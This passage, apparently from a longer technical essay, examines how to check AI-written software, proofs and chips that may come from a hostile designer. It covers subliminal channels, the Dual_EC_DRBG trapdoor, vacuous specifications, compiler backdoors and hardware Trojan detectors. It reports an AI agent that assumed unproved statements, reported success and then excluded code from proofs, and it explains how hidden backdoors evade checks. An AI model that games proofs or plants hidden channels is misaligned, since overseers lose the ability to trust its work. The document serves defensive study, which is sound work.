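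### Channels that nobody put in the model

A proof of noninterference covers only the outputs in the model. If f contains only the lock's answers, the proof can succeed even if the lock leaks its code through timing. Adding the response time to f fixes that, but the lock could still leak its code through power consumption, electromagnetic radiation, heat or sound. Engineers call these side channels.

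A check can sometimes catch a side channel without modelling it. Eighteen of the 28 Trojans above leaked through power use, leakage currents or radio signals. Duque Antón and colleagues found them because each one also changed some register or output that the model includes. But a chip can leak through its power use without any extra parts, because handling a 1 may take a slightly different amount of energy from handling a 0. A hostile designer could choose the valid circuit in which that difference is largest.

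A common defence is masking. Instead of storing a secret bit b directly, the chip picks a random bit r and stores r and b XOR r separately. Neither value alone carries any information about b. *aLEAKator* (2025) checks masked hardware and the software that runs on it against an explicit model of what an attacker can measure. When it can't determine whether there is a leak, it reports a possible one. This produces false alarms but is the right choice if the designer may be hostile. A passing result still covers only the measurements included in the model.

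The Hertzbleed attack of 2022 showed how such a model can be wrong. Programmers had long protected cryptographic code by making it take the same number of clock cycles for every key. But many Intel and AMD processors adjust their clock speed according to power consumption, which depends on the data being processed. The same number of cycles could therefore take different amounts of time, and the attack recovered a secret key from code that was constant-time by the usual definition.

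### Outputs that are supposed to look random

Many cryptographic programs have to make random choices, which a designer can use as a channel that is much harder to close. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described it in 1983 with a story about two prisoners. The warden lets them exchange messages as long as he can read them, and the prisoners sign their messages digitally so that he can't forge any. In many signature schemes, one message has a huge number of valid signatures, and the signer picks a random number that determines which one is used. A prisoner can therefore send a hidden message through the choice of signature, which Simmons called a subliminal channel.

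The simplest version works with almost any such scheme. To send one hidden byte, the signer keeps signing the same message with fresh random numbers until the last byte of the signature is the one he wants, which takes 256 attempts on average. The warden sees an innocent message with a valid signature. If the signer encrypts the hidden bytes first, they look random, and no practical statistical test would detect them. A hostile program that signs documents for its user could leak a 128-bit key in 16 signatures.

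Simmons later showed that DSA, a U.S. government signature standard, has room for far more. A DSA signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), where r depends on a secret one-time number t, and

s = (h + x·r) / t mod q.

Here h is a digest of the message, x is the signing key and q is a public prime number. Anyone who knows x can solve for t:

t = (h + x·r) / s mod q.

The signer can therefore replace t with an encrypted message that an accomplice with the signing key can read. In the original version of DSA, t had 160 bits, enough for about 20 characters per signature.

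Noninterference doesn't help much here because an honest signature also depends on the signing key and on random numbers. Honest and malicious programs therefore both fail the strict test, and their outputs look the same to an outsider without the key. The reliable remedy is to prevent the designer from making the random choices.

The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the U.S. standards agency NIST published in 2006. It came from the National Security Agency (NSA). It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which one can add points together. Computing sP, which is P added to itself s times, is easy, while finding s from P and sP is believed to be infeasible. In each round the generator takes its secret state s, computes a new state s′, and outputs most of the bits of a third number:

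s′ = x(sP), output = x(s′Q) without its first 16 bits,

where x(·) means the first coordinate of a point.

Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. From one output, he can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits and recover the point s′Q. Multiplying it by e gives e·s′Q = s′P, whose first coordinate is the generator's next state. He can then predict every later output and the encryption keys that other programs make from those outputs. Whoever picks Q can easily choose it so that he knows e, and nobody else can tell by looking at Q.

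Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, and said they weren't accusing anyone of doing it. In 2013 The New York Times reported, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that the NSA had created the weakness on purpose. NIST told people to stop using the generator, and dropped it from its recommendations the next year. Academic researchers then showed that the trapdoor works in practice by replacing Q with points of their own in several widely used encryption libraries and decrypting connections. Nobody has publicly produced the number e for the official Q, so the claim that the NSA has it is still an inference, though a fairly strong one.

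Even a correct formal proof that a program implements Dual_EC_DRBG exactly as the standard describes wouldn't help, because the danger is in Q, a constant that the standard itself prescribes. Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, used the generator with a different Q. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorized code in its products, and outside researchers worked out that someone had replaced Juniper's Q with another. That single change would have let anyone who knew the matching e decrypt customers' private network traffic.

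## Specifications, proofs and checkers written by AI

The danger in Dual_EC_DRBG came from its specification, which people wrote. An AI system that writes a program can also write the program's specification, proof and tests, as well as the proof checker. The user then depends on every step between what they want and the machine that runs, and the untrusted designer may have worked on all of them.

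| Link in the chain | What a careless or hostile author could slip in | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement of the wish | Assumptions that nothing satisfies, a misleading definition, a missing requirement | A search for an example that meets the assumptions; a person who reads the definitions |
| Proof | A skipped step or an extra axiom | A proof checker that lists every axiom used |
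| Solver | A false "no counterexample exists" | A certificate that a small program can check |
| Proof checker | A bug, or a false verdict on the screen | A second checker, and a proof about the checker itself |
| Compiler | A function that is not in the source code | A comparison with the output of an unrelated compiler |
| Hardware | Gates that are not in the design | Equivalence checking of the gate list, then inspection of the chip |

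### A three-line specification that proves nothing

Suppose an AI system delivers a program for the door lock with a proof and the following specification, which treats codes as whole numbers from 0 to 2^128 − 1:

1. Suppose the list L has at least two entries, in strictly increasing order,
2. and its last entry is 0, which marks the end of the list.
3. Then, for every card x, the lock opens exactly when x is one of the entries before the marker.

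Each line looks reasonable. A sorted list is quick to search, programmers often mark the end of a list with a zero, and the word "exactly" in line 3 rules out extra codes. But no list can meet both the assumption that it is increasing and the assumption that it ends in 0, because the last entry of an increasing list is its largest and 0 is the smallest code. The statement is therefore true of every lock, including one that opens for any card, and the proof checker correctly accepts the proof.

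Logicians call such a statement vacuous. One way to detect it is to have a solver search for a list that satisfies lines 1 and 2. Another is to break the lock on purpose, for instance by making it open for everyone, and check whether the proof still works.

Using the largest code as the end marker would fix the vacuity, but line 3 could still mislead. Another file has to define when a card "is" an entry. If that definition treats two codes as equal when their first 64 bits agree, each enrolled code opens the door for 2^64 different cards, and the three lines don't change. This specification would pass both checks, because many lists now meet its assumptions and a lock that opens for everyone would violate it. To find the flaw, a person has to read the definition or test the statement on a well-chosen case, such as a card that differs from an enrolled code only in its last bit.

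*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) lists eight ways in which a proof can certify a requirement falsely. Besides vacuity, they include requirements that contradict each other and properties so weak that they still hold after somebody changes the design. Software can test for seven of them. The other is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the user's sentence, and no program can decide whether it does, because the user's sentence is ordinary prose. FCP, short for Formal Context Protocol, therefore has two AI systems translate each requirement without seeing the design or each other's translation. A solver then looks for a behavior that one translation allows and the other forbids, and a person judges that example instead of reading formulas.

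Shashank tried this on four small hardware designs, using Claude models for the translation. In 244 cases, a design violated a requirement. A user who trusted the AI-written properties whenever the prover confirmed them would have accepted 56 of these cases, or 23 percent, while FCP certified none. Only 44 of the 98 AI-written translations matched the intended meaning. In one, the model turned the rule that nothing may be added to a full queue into an assumption, so the proof no longer covered what happens when something is added to a full queue.

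All 45 disagreements between the two translators came from real errors, but when the translators agreed, they were wrong in two of 11 cases. A second experiment, on ten programming tasks, showed how misleading agreement can be. Each task contained a deliberate contradiction, such as a shop that ships free from $50 but must never charge less when a customer adds an item. With $4.99 shipping, a $49.99 cart costs $54.98, which is more than a $50 cart that ships free. Three models each wrote code and tests for it. Every program passed its tests but violated the request, and in nine of the ten tasks all three models resolved the contradiction in the same way.

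FCP certified three of the 33 violations in that experiment, all in a task about gift cards, where both translators and all three models had interpreted an ambiguous rule the same way. An extra translator, told to pick the reading nobody else had chosen, removed the three errors, but Shashank added that step after seeing them. A hostile model could produce this agreement deliberately if copies of it filled all the roles. FCP also requires a lot of human review. On the reference hardware designs, the rule that let no violation through accepted only 31 of 104 translations without it.

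### Why the author of a proof can go untrusted

George Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a way to run a stranger's machine code safely. The user publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may read and write only certain parts of memory. The stranger sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy. The user's computer builds a logical formula from the program. For example, for every instruction that reads memory at an address a, it adds the condition that a lies in the permitted range. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. A small checker then tests whether the stranger's proof is a valid proof of the formula.

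The user's computer builds the formula from the program that arrived, so the stranger can't use a proof about some other, harmless program. If somebody alters the program on the way, the old proof usually won't fit the new formula. If it still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy. The user doesn't have to know who wrote the program or the proof. Necula and Peter Lee had tested the idea in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further safety checks.

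The user still has to trust the policy, the checker and the program that builds the formula. These can be small because the stranger has already found the proof. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle also rely on a small kernel to check every step.

However, a kernel accepts whatever the author declares as an axiom, and in Lean an author can also write `sorry` where a proof is missing. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, which exposes both. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, allowed only Lean's three standard axioms and banned `native_decide`. This command settles a step by running compiled code, so the user must also trust Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel.

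This kind of audit is needed in practice. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an AI agent that couldn't prove some of the required statements about its encryption code. It used `pragma Assume`, which tells the prover to take a statement as true, and reported success. A reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the command in the agent's instructions. The agent then excluded code from the proof in many places. Philipp couldn't ban that automatically because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

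In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend Necula's idea from programs to an AI system's answers, and call this proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a rule φ, and an answer y to signed inputs x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. In their tax example, the AI system would return the amount owed with a proof that this amount follows from the documents and the published rules. An independent validator checks the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user commits the question, the rule, the answer, the proof and the validator's version to a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The user reveals the proof only in an audit.

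The ledger makes it hard to deny later what the system answered or which check it passed, but it doesn't make the check stronger. Avni and colleagues restrict the method to rules that a computer can always decide, stated in logic with bounded ranges or as conditions on signals over a limited time. They exclude free-form prose, forged inputs and mistakes in the rules. Most plans a user might ask an AI system for contain some free-form prose.

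### What AI systems have proved so far

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications in three verification languages. In vericoding, a model is given a specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. These results are a year old, and current models can probably do much better. By September 2026 Axiom Prover, the leading entry on Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, had solved 264 of them. Both the benchmark and the leaderboard measure whether a model can find a proof, not whether the specification excludes a backdoor.

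In a study of larger programs, Philipp had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proofs. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. The software totals about 77,700 lines and includes encryption, secure network connections and a chat client. The prover confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations, of which 5,039 belong to one component that a person had written. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a similar program. He calls this single comparison illustrative.

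The number of obligations makes the result sound stronger than it is. For a few components, such as the AES cipher, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For most of the others, including every network protocol, they show only that the program never crashes in certain ways, such as by reading outside its memory. A program that secretly sent its keys to an outsider could pass all the proofs of this second kind.

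Some real defects did pass. The SSH standard for secure remote login derives each key by hashing four values in a fixed order:

HASH(K, H, X, session_id).

The agent's code hashed its inputs in the wrong order, as HASH(K, X, H, session_id). Every proof obligation still held, because nobody had specified the order. The opening exchange with another computer also worked, because it doesn't use the keys derived from this hash. The first encrypted packet failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In another case, an encoding routine was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme, and standard test values for the larger versions revealed the error.

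Testing against other people's software is a good way to catch mistakes like these, because that software doesn't share the agent's misreading. Such testing would do less against sabotage, because a hostile author would put the flaw somewhere an ordinary connection never reaches.

### Checking the solver and the checker

When a solver reports that no card opens the lock wrongly, the user can't test that answer and has to trust a large program that may have bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example from z3, a widely used solver. Z3 was asked whether a set B that contains 0 and is chosen from the numbers 0 to 3 can have four elements when joined with itself. It reported that no solution exists, although {0, 1, 2, 3} is one.

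The remedy is a certificate, a list of small steps that lead from the problem to a contradiction. Take four conditions on two yes-or-no values x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A certificate that nothing satisfies all four conditions needs two steps. The first step derives x from conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and condition 2 would fail. The second step derives a contradiction from x and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 fails. Because each step lists its reasons, the checker never has to search, so it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

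Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write such checkers along with the proofs that they are correct. He stated what he wanted and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the code or the proofs. For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers, one in Isabelle and one in the programming language Rust. The proofs for the Rust checkers relied on the solver z3, so Philipp had the new checkers verify every answer z3 had given in those proofs. All 3,726 answers, from 20 program packages, passed, though the agents had built the certificate format for exactly this set. Checking took about as long as the original verification.

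The work also exposed errors in three existing proof checkers. One accepted the claim "this is a contradiction" with no reasons given. In another case, a solver called Sundance ignored some of the commands in its input and produced a valid proof about a different problem. The user's own software therefore has to read the original problem and check that the certificate is about it, which is why Necula had the user's computer build the formula.

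Philipp then tested his own system by planting 61 defects. None got past the verified checkers or the step that confirmed the solver had received the right question, but 14 got past the ordinary code that controlled the agents' work. For example, agents weren't allowed to edit a finished specification in the editor but could change it with a simple shell command. The system missed all seven tests that were written to test nothing. In one attack, a hidden setting made the program print "verified" for a proof that the checker had rejected. After repairs, the system stopped all 61, though Philipp made the repairs with those attacks in mind. A determined agent could still disable the controls, which run under the agents' own user account.

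The specification would permit other backdoors. It requires only that the problem has no solution whenever the checker accepts a certificate. A checker that rejects good certificates whenever a secret trigger appears satisfies this, and so does one that copies everything it reads to an extra output. Philipp didn't build these backdoors, but the wording of the theorem allows them. To exclude them, the specification would have to state which certificates the checker must accept and what else it may output.

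### Compilers and chips

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack on the compiler in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations when compiling its own source code. He compiled this version once and then deleted both alterations from the source. The source code was then clean, but every new compiler built with the altered one still contained both alterations.

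David A. Wheeler worked out a reply in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Let S be the compiler's source code, A the suspect compiler program that supposedly came from compiling S with itself, and T an unrelated compiler. The user does two compilations:

B = T(S), C = B(S).

B's bytes will differ from A's, because T translates code in its own way. But B and an honest A follow the same source code, so both must turn S into the same output. C should therefore match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, C and A will differ, because C comes from a clean compiler. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied this method to the large C compiler GCC and also used it to detect a small, deliberately corrupted compiler.

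The method requires that compiling the same source twice gives the same result and that T doesn't contain a matching backdoor. T may be slow and can have other bugs, as long as it translates S correctly. The backdoor condition matters most with an untrusted AI system, which could put the same backdoor in both compilers if it wrote them. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, so a backdoor written openly in S would survive. Philipp's SPARK programs are compiled with GCC, which nobody has verified, so their proofs cover only the source code.

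Hickey tried to connect a theorem to a manufactured chip through a series of checks. Over five weeks, he directed AI agents that produced a compiler, a small operating program and a processor design, which he sent to a shared manufacturing run. Lean's kernel checked the first link in the hardware chain, and solvers checked that each later version of the circuit matched the one before. In the version he first submitted, only 288 of the chip's 902 flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) came from sources that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from circuit code that the agents had written directly. The kernel can't check whether the specification is what the person wants or whether the person understands what the theorem states. To address the second problem, Hickey had the agents add simpler restatements and prove that each follows from the original theorem, so a reader who relies on them may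 underestimate what has been proved but won't overestimate it.

AI systems can also write tests for chips, but it is easy to measure the wrong thing when evaluating this ability. In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid 124 security flaws in 31 circuits and asked three models for test plans without showing them the flaws. The provider accepted 1,857 of 1,860 responses as correctly formatted, but only nine could run, because the test software enforced a rule about resetting the circuit that the models hadn't been given. The experiment therefore can't show how good the models are at finding flaws.

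For comparison, a simple test generator without AI found 36 of the flaws with 32 test steps, 75 with 64 steps and 78 with 128 steps. Going from 64 to 128 steps added only three, so longer generic tests probably wouldn't have found most of the remaining 46. Xiao and colleagues made sure every flaw was reachable and visible from outside, which a saboteur wouldn't do.

### 722 mathematical manuscripts

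On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and are grouped into 372 families of related results (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Two months earlier, OpenAI had published ten results, each with a Lean proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*). Only about 42 percent of the main results in the October release had a Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

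OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

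A proof checker reliably catches errors such as a wrong sign. If a result has a complete Lean proof with no added axioms, readers can be confident that the formal statement follows from its definitions. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted by Infobae, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable. He is concerned about the more than half of the proofs that have no Lean version, and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

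Readers of a Lean-checked result still have to compare the formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. The model may have proved a weaker theorem, added an assumption that makes the problem easy, or defined a familiar term in an unfamiliar way. Lean also can't check whether the result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

Even the part that people have to check takes a long time at this scale. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant. Only one had a formal proof, and for that one he could check just the statement and its definitions. Checking only these would also protect a reader against the danger Christiano described, a valid proof with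 a hidden message, because nobody would need to read the proof. But mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, and for that they would have to read what the model wrote.

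## Searching for parts that do no visible work

The backdoored door lock contains up to 256 gates that make no difference until somebody presents the secret code k. A hostile designer has good reason to build it this way, because testers would probably notice a backdoor that acted during testing. But the gates are still in the design, so a checker can search for parts that ordinary use never exercises, without knowing the trigger or the payload or having a complete specification.

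### Logic that made no difference in any test

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced a method called unused circuit identification (UCI). It lists every pair of signals in a circuit where data flows from one to the other, directly or through other gates. It then simulates the circuit on the tests that engineers already use to verify it, and compares the two signals in each pair at every step. If they ever differ, UCI drops the pair from the list, because the logic between them has had an effect. For each pair that remains, the circuit would have passed every test with a plain wire in place of the logic between the two signals.

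In the lock, let h be the honest output, which is 1 for enrolled codes, and let t be the output of the gates that detect k. The final output is h OR t. If no test card is k, then t is 0 and the final output equals h in every test. So the pair (h, final output) stays on the list, and the gate between those two signals is where the backdoor joins the circuit.

UCI would also flag parts of a lock with no malicious circuitry. Suppose a chain of AND gates compares the card with an enrolled code one bit at a time. The last gate only matters for a card that has the first 127 bits right and the last one wrong. If no test uses such a card, UCI flags the gate, and replacing it with a wire would make the lock accept that card.

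So BlueChip, the system Hicks and colleagues built, puts a wire in place of the circuitry UCI flags but still computes the old value as well. If the two values ever differ, the chip is about to do something it never did during testing. BlueChip then interrupts the processor, and a software routine carries out the current instruction as the processor's published instruction set defines it. The routine must also avoid the removed parts, so it computes an OR, for example, from other operations.

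They tried this on the core of Leon3, an open-source processor, with three attacks of their own. The first gives an ordinary program the operating system's privileges, the second lets it read and write any memory address, and the third starts to hand control to code hidden in the processor. The table shows how many suspicious pairs remained as they added tests.

| Attack | Before testing | Leon3's own tests | Plus official SPARC tests | Plus five custom tests | Pairs that belong to the attack |
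|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileges | 3,046 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |
| Memory access | 3,098 | 110 | 94 | 46 | 8 |
| Hidden code | 3,051 | 103 | 87 | 39 | 1 |

In all three cases, 38 of the final pairs were false alarms. BlueChip stopped every attack. The processor kept working after two of them, but after an attempted memory attack it got stuck calling the software routine repeatedly. The false alarms had little effect on speed. On average, the software routine slowed programs by 0.3 percent and the added hardware slowed them by about 1.4 percent.

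The five custom tests removed more than half of the remaining suspects, so the quality of the tests matters a great deal. The tests must also come from a trustworthy source. Hicks and colleagues assume that a few rogue employees wrote the malicious part and that a separate team did the testing. That assumption fails if an AI system supplies both the design and the tests, and the user then needs tests from another source.

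### Wires that almost never matter

FANCI, which a group at Columbia University published in 2013, works without any tests. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues describe it in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (2014). For each wire in a circuit, FANCI looks at the inputs that feed it and computes a control value for each one:

control value = (input settings where flipping this input changes the wire) / (all input settings).

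For a two-input XOR gate, flipping either input always changes the output, so both control values are 1. For a two-input AND gate, both control values are 1/2, because flipping one input changes the output only when the other is 1.

In a trigger that recognises one particular 8-bit code, flipping a single input bit changes the result only if the other seven bits already match. This happens in 1 of 2^7 cases, so each bit's control value is 1/128. For the 128-bit code k, it is 1/2^127, or about 6 × 10^-39. FANCI flags a wire when the control values of its inputs are very low on average, or when the wire almost always carries the same value.

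Computing the exact control value for k would require trying all 2^128 input settings, so FANCI estimates it from a fixed number of them. Random testing of the lock was hopeless because it had to hit k, but FANCI only has to distinguish a tiny control value from an ordinary one, which takes few samples. With 100 random settings, an input whose control value is 1/4 would show no effect only about three times in ten trillion, while an input to the detector for k would almost certainly show none. With 10,000 settings, an input to the 8-bit trigger would show an effect about 78 times, and if an input showed none, we could be 95 percent confident that its control value was below about 3 in 10,000. Seeing no effect is therefore a reason to flag the wire.

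Someone has to choose the control value below which a gate counts as suspicious. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*, a 2018 survey, warns that a high threshold produces many false alarms and a low one can miss Trojans. No threshold would separate k from the enrolled codes in the lock, because the gates that recognise k have the same control values as the gates that recognise an enrolled code. A lock with 500 enrolled codes would therefore have 501 suspicious recognisers. Comparing each of them with the list of enrolled codes would be tedious, but it would expose k.

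FANCI's developers, a group at Columbia, tested it in a contest in 2013. Research groups from several continents hid backdoors in chip designs they chose, and the Columbia group had about three days to find them, with roughly an hour of manual work per design. FANCI found every stealthy backdoor, including one with a 66-bit trigger. It found only a few of the backdoors that were often active, and missed one that turned on whenever the chip was reset. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the design, and the analysis of some of the largest designs didn't finish in time.

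Waksman and colleagues conclude that engineers should combine FANCI with ordinary testing, because FANCI should flag a backdoor that acts rarely and tests should reveal one that acts often. This is a good argument as long as the backdoor's behavior would fail the tests, which it won't if the specification doesn't cover that behavior.

### Inputs that stop mattering

*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) combines the two ideas. Like UCI, it records what the tests exercise, but it looks for suspicious inputs instead of suspicious logic. It treats every case the tests never reached as a don't-care condition, then checks whether any of the circuit's inputs have become redundant.

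Suppose a circuit should output d1 AND d2, but a Trojan makes it output (NOT d1) AND d2 when two other inputs, t1 and t2, are both 1. No test has set both to 1. If the output in that untested case can be anything, the simplest circuit that fits the tests is d1 AND d2, which doesn't use t1 or t2. VeriTrust therefore reports both as possible trigger inputs.

Zhang and colleagues inserted 33 Trojans, taken or adapted from public collections and earlier papers, into a design with a 32-bit processor. VeriTrust detected all of them using the 17 tests that came with the design, and the tests took about 35 percent longer to run. UCI missed four of the nine Trojans inserted at the level of individual gates. VeriTrust's list of suspects was shorter than UCI's but of the same order of magnitude.

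VeriTrust guarantees detection only for Trojans that have at least one input the honest function doesn't use. The code k arrives on the same 128 wires as every other card, so the guarantee doesn't cover this Trojan. Zhang and colleagues expect extensive testing to catch Trojans without inputs of their own, but it wouldn't catch this one. Duque Antón and colleagues point out that researchers have also built malicious circuits that UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust missed.

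### Parts that are supposed to sit idle

Many idle parts serve a purpose. A door lock might have an input from the building's fire alarm that opens the door for everyone. If no test sets off the alarm, UCI will flag that input. It can't distinguish the fire release from a backdoor, because in both cases a rare event opens the door to people without an enrolled code. Removing the fire release could kill somebody. Error handling, safety interlocks and spare memory that takes over when another part fails are also idle nearly all the time. FANCI also has trouble with rare conditions. A harmless circuit that checks whether a 32-bit counter has reached zero gets the same control values as a 32-bit trigger.

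*Design for Assurance* (2023) says that no strict line separates a hardware Trojan from a design flaw that tests rarely reach, except that somebody intended the Trojan. Its method first flags cells that seldom change their output or that never receive certain combinations of inputs, then uses formal proof to work out what condition would activate them. Knowing the condition makes the part much easier for an engineer to judge, since a lock that opens for one particular 128-bit number is harder to accept than one that opens when the fire alarm sounds.

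A user could also require the AI designer to supply, for each flagged part, an input that activates it and the requirement it serves. This is easy for the fire release. For the gates that detect k, the designer would have to reveal k or claim that no input activates them. If it claims that, the user can remove the gates and use a solver to check whether the circuit's behavior has changed. An innocent explanation doesn't rule out a second use, though, because the part that releases the door in a fire could also respond to something else.

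### What debloating removes by mistake

Programmers have tried the more drastic approach of removing whatever a user doesn't need, which they call debloating. They do it mainly to make programs smaller and leave attackers less code to exploit. The results show what could happen to a user who treated every idle part as a threat.

For *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) had two people independently cut 11 programs by hand to the code needed for a single task. The two largely agreed on what to keep. They reduced `sort`, which puts lines of text in order, from 15,594 lines to 5,730, and the web server nginx from 80,357 to 34,956. So even in benign software, more than half the code may be unnecessary for a particular user.

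Bilal and colleagues then compared eight automatic tools with the versions made by hand. Tools that keep only the code that the tests run cut far too much. Two of them, Blade and Chisel, removed on average 71 and 73 percent of the lines that people had kept, and in the worst case Blade removed 94 percent. Three tools that analyse the code without running tests rarely removed a needed function, but on average they kept between 66 and 85 percent of the functions that should have been removed. Part of the difference comes from the setup of the comparison, because the people kept error handling on purpose, while a tool that relies on tests has no basis for keeping error handling that the tests don't run.

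Still, the individual cases are serious. The program `rm` deletes files, and it has a guard that skips the entries "." and "..", which stand for the current directory and its parent. Blade removed the guard and then tested the altered program, which deleted the `/bin` directory of its container and crashed the whole process. Blade also removed the locks that stop parallel parts of `sort` from corrupting each other's data. Tests can easily miss such a fault because it may appear only under heavy load.

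Adding ordinary tests wouldn't fix all of this. For example, `mkdir` has code that reports an error when the operating system fails to create a directory. To trigger some of these failures, a tester would have to change the program's environment, such as by filling up the disk's file table. The test suites that debloating tools use don't do that.

Removing only part of a feature's code can also cause problems. One tool produced a version of the compression program `gzip` that was meant only to decompress files, but some of the compression code remained. A user who asked for compression would lose the original file without getting a compressed one.

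*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) found that eight of ten tools produced at least one faulty program, and concluded that the tools weren't mature enough for real-world software. It recommends more work on replacing removed code with code that handles the error or redirects the program, which is close to what BlueChip does in hardware. A program that stops when it reaches a removed part is much safer than one that carries on without it. Of the tools Bilal and colleagues tested, Razor at least makes the program stop, while programs cut by Chisel and Blade can continue into code that was never supposed to run.

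### Circuits and code written by AI

There seems to be no published test of UCI, FANCI or VeriTrust on circuits that an AI system designed. Recent work has tried other approaches. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a language model to find the lines of a circuit's source code that contain a Trojan. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) defends against language models that were poisoned during training to write a Trojan into the circuit when the user's request contains a trigger. The defence is applied while the model generates the circuit, and it cut the attack's average success rate across three models from 89 percent to under 2 percent. This result is little evidence about a model that hides functions without such a trigger.

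For software, AI systems may make the search harder simply by leaving more unused material lying around. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared functions written by people with functions that three models wrote from the same descriptions. The models' code was generally simpler but more prone to unused constructs. In 285,249 Python functions per model, an automatic checker counted 32,992 unused arguments for ChatGPT, 111,703 for DeepSeek-Coder and 213,264 for Qwen2.5-Coder. (An argument is a value that a function receives from the code that calls it.)

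These models are old, and the ChatGPT code dates from April 2023. The experiment may also have inflated the numbers, because it gave DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each function's first line, including its list of arguments, without the rest of the program. If the description didn't explain what an argument was for, leaving it unused was reasonable.

An unused argument is also much less worrying than a trigger. Its control value is exactly zero, so no input can make it do anything. The control values in the detector for k are tiny but not zero. Compilers can often prove that a piece of code has no effect and remove it. If the user has the compiler do this first, there will be fewer harmless parts to look through, and the gates or lines that act only on a rare input will still be there.

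## Measuring needless complexity by compression

UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust search a design for individual parts that seldom matter. A user can also measure how much information the whole design contains beyond what the specification calls for. Any secret code or message the designer hides would be part of this extra information. If somebody can rebuild the entire design from its specification and a very short set of instructions, the design has little room for a hidden code or message.

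The length of a design's shortest complete description is a better measure of its room for hidden malicious content than the number of gates or lines of code. A memory chip may have billions of cells, but nearly all of them are copies of one cell, and a few sentences can explain how to arrange them.

### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object d, written K(d), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints d and then stops. It is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, though Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a complexity of perhaps a hundred bits, because a short loop prints it, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, a post on the computer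 scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, describes K as a clear, observer-independent way to define what it means for a string to have no patterns.

K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. Theorists can usually ignore this constant, but it matters if a hostile designer chooses the language. The designer could include a command that prints the whole design, including its backdoor, and the design's description would then be one word long. The user therefore has to choose the language before the designer starts work.

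The useful measure for checking designs is the conditional description length K(d|s), the length of the shortest program that prints the design d when given the specification s. Suppose a door lock has 150 enrolled codes, each made of 128 random bits. The simplest design, with separate gates for each code, has about 29,000 gates, and listing them and their connections takes about 920,000 bits. K(d), the length of the shortest program that prints d without being given s, is at least roughly 19,200 bits, because the 150 codes can be read from the design. But the user supplied those codes in the specification, so a short program that is given s can go through them and print the gates for each one. K(d|s) may therefore be only one or two thousand bits.

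### How much a design can hide

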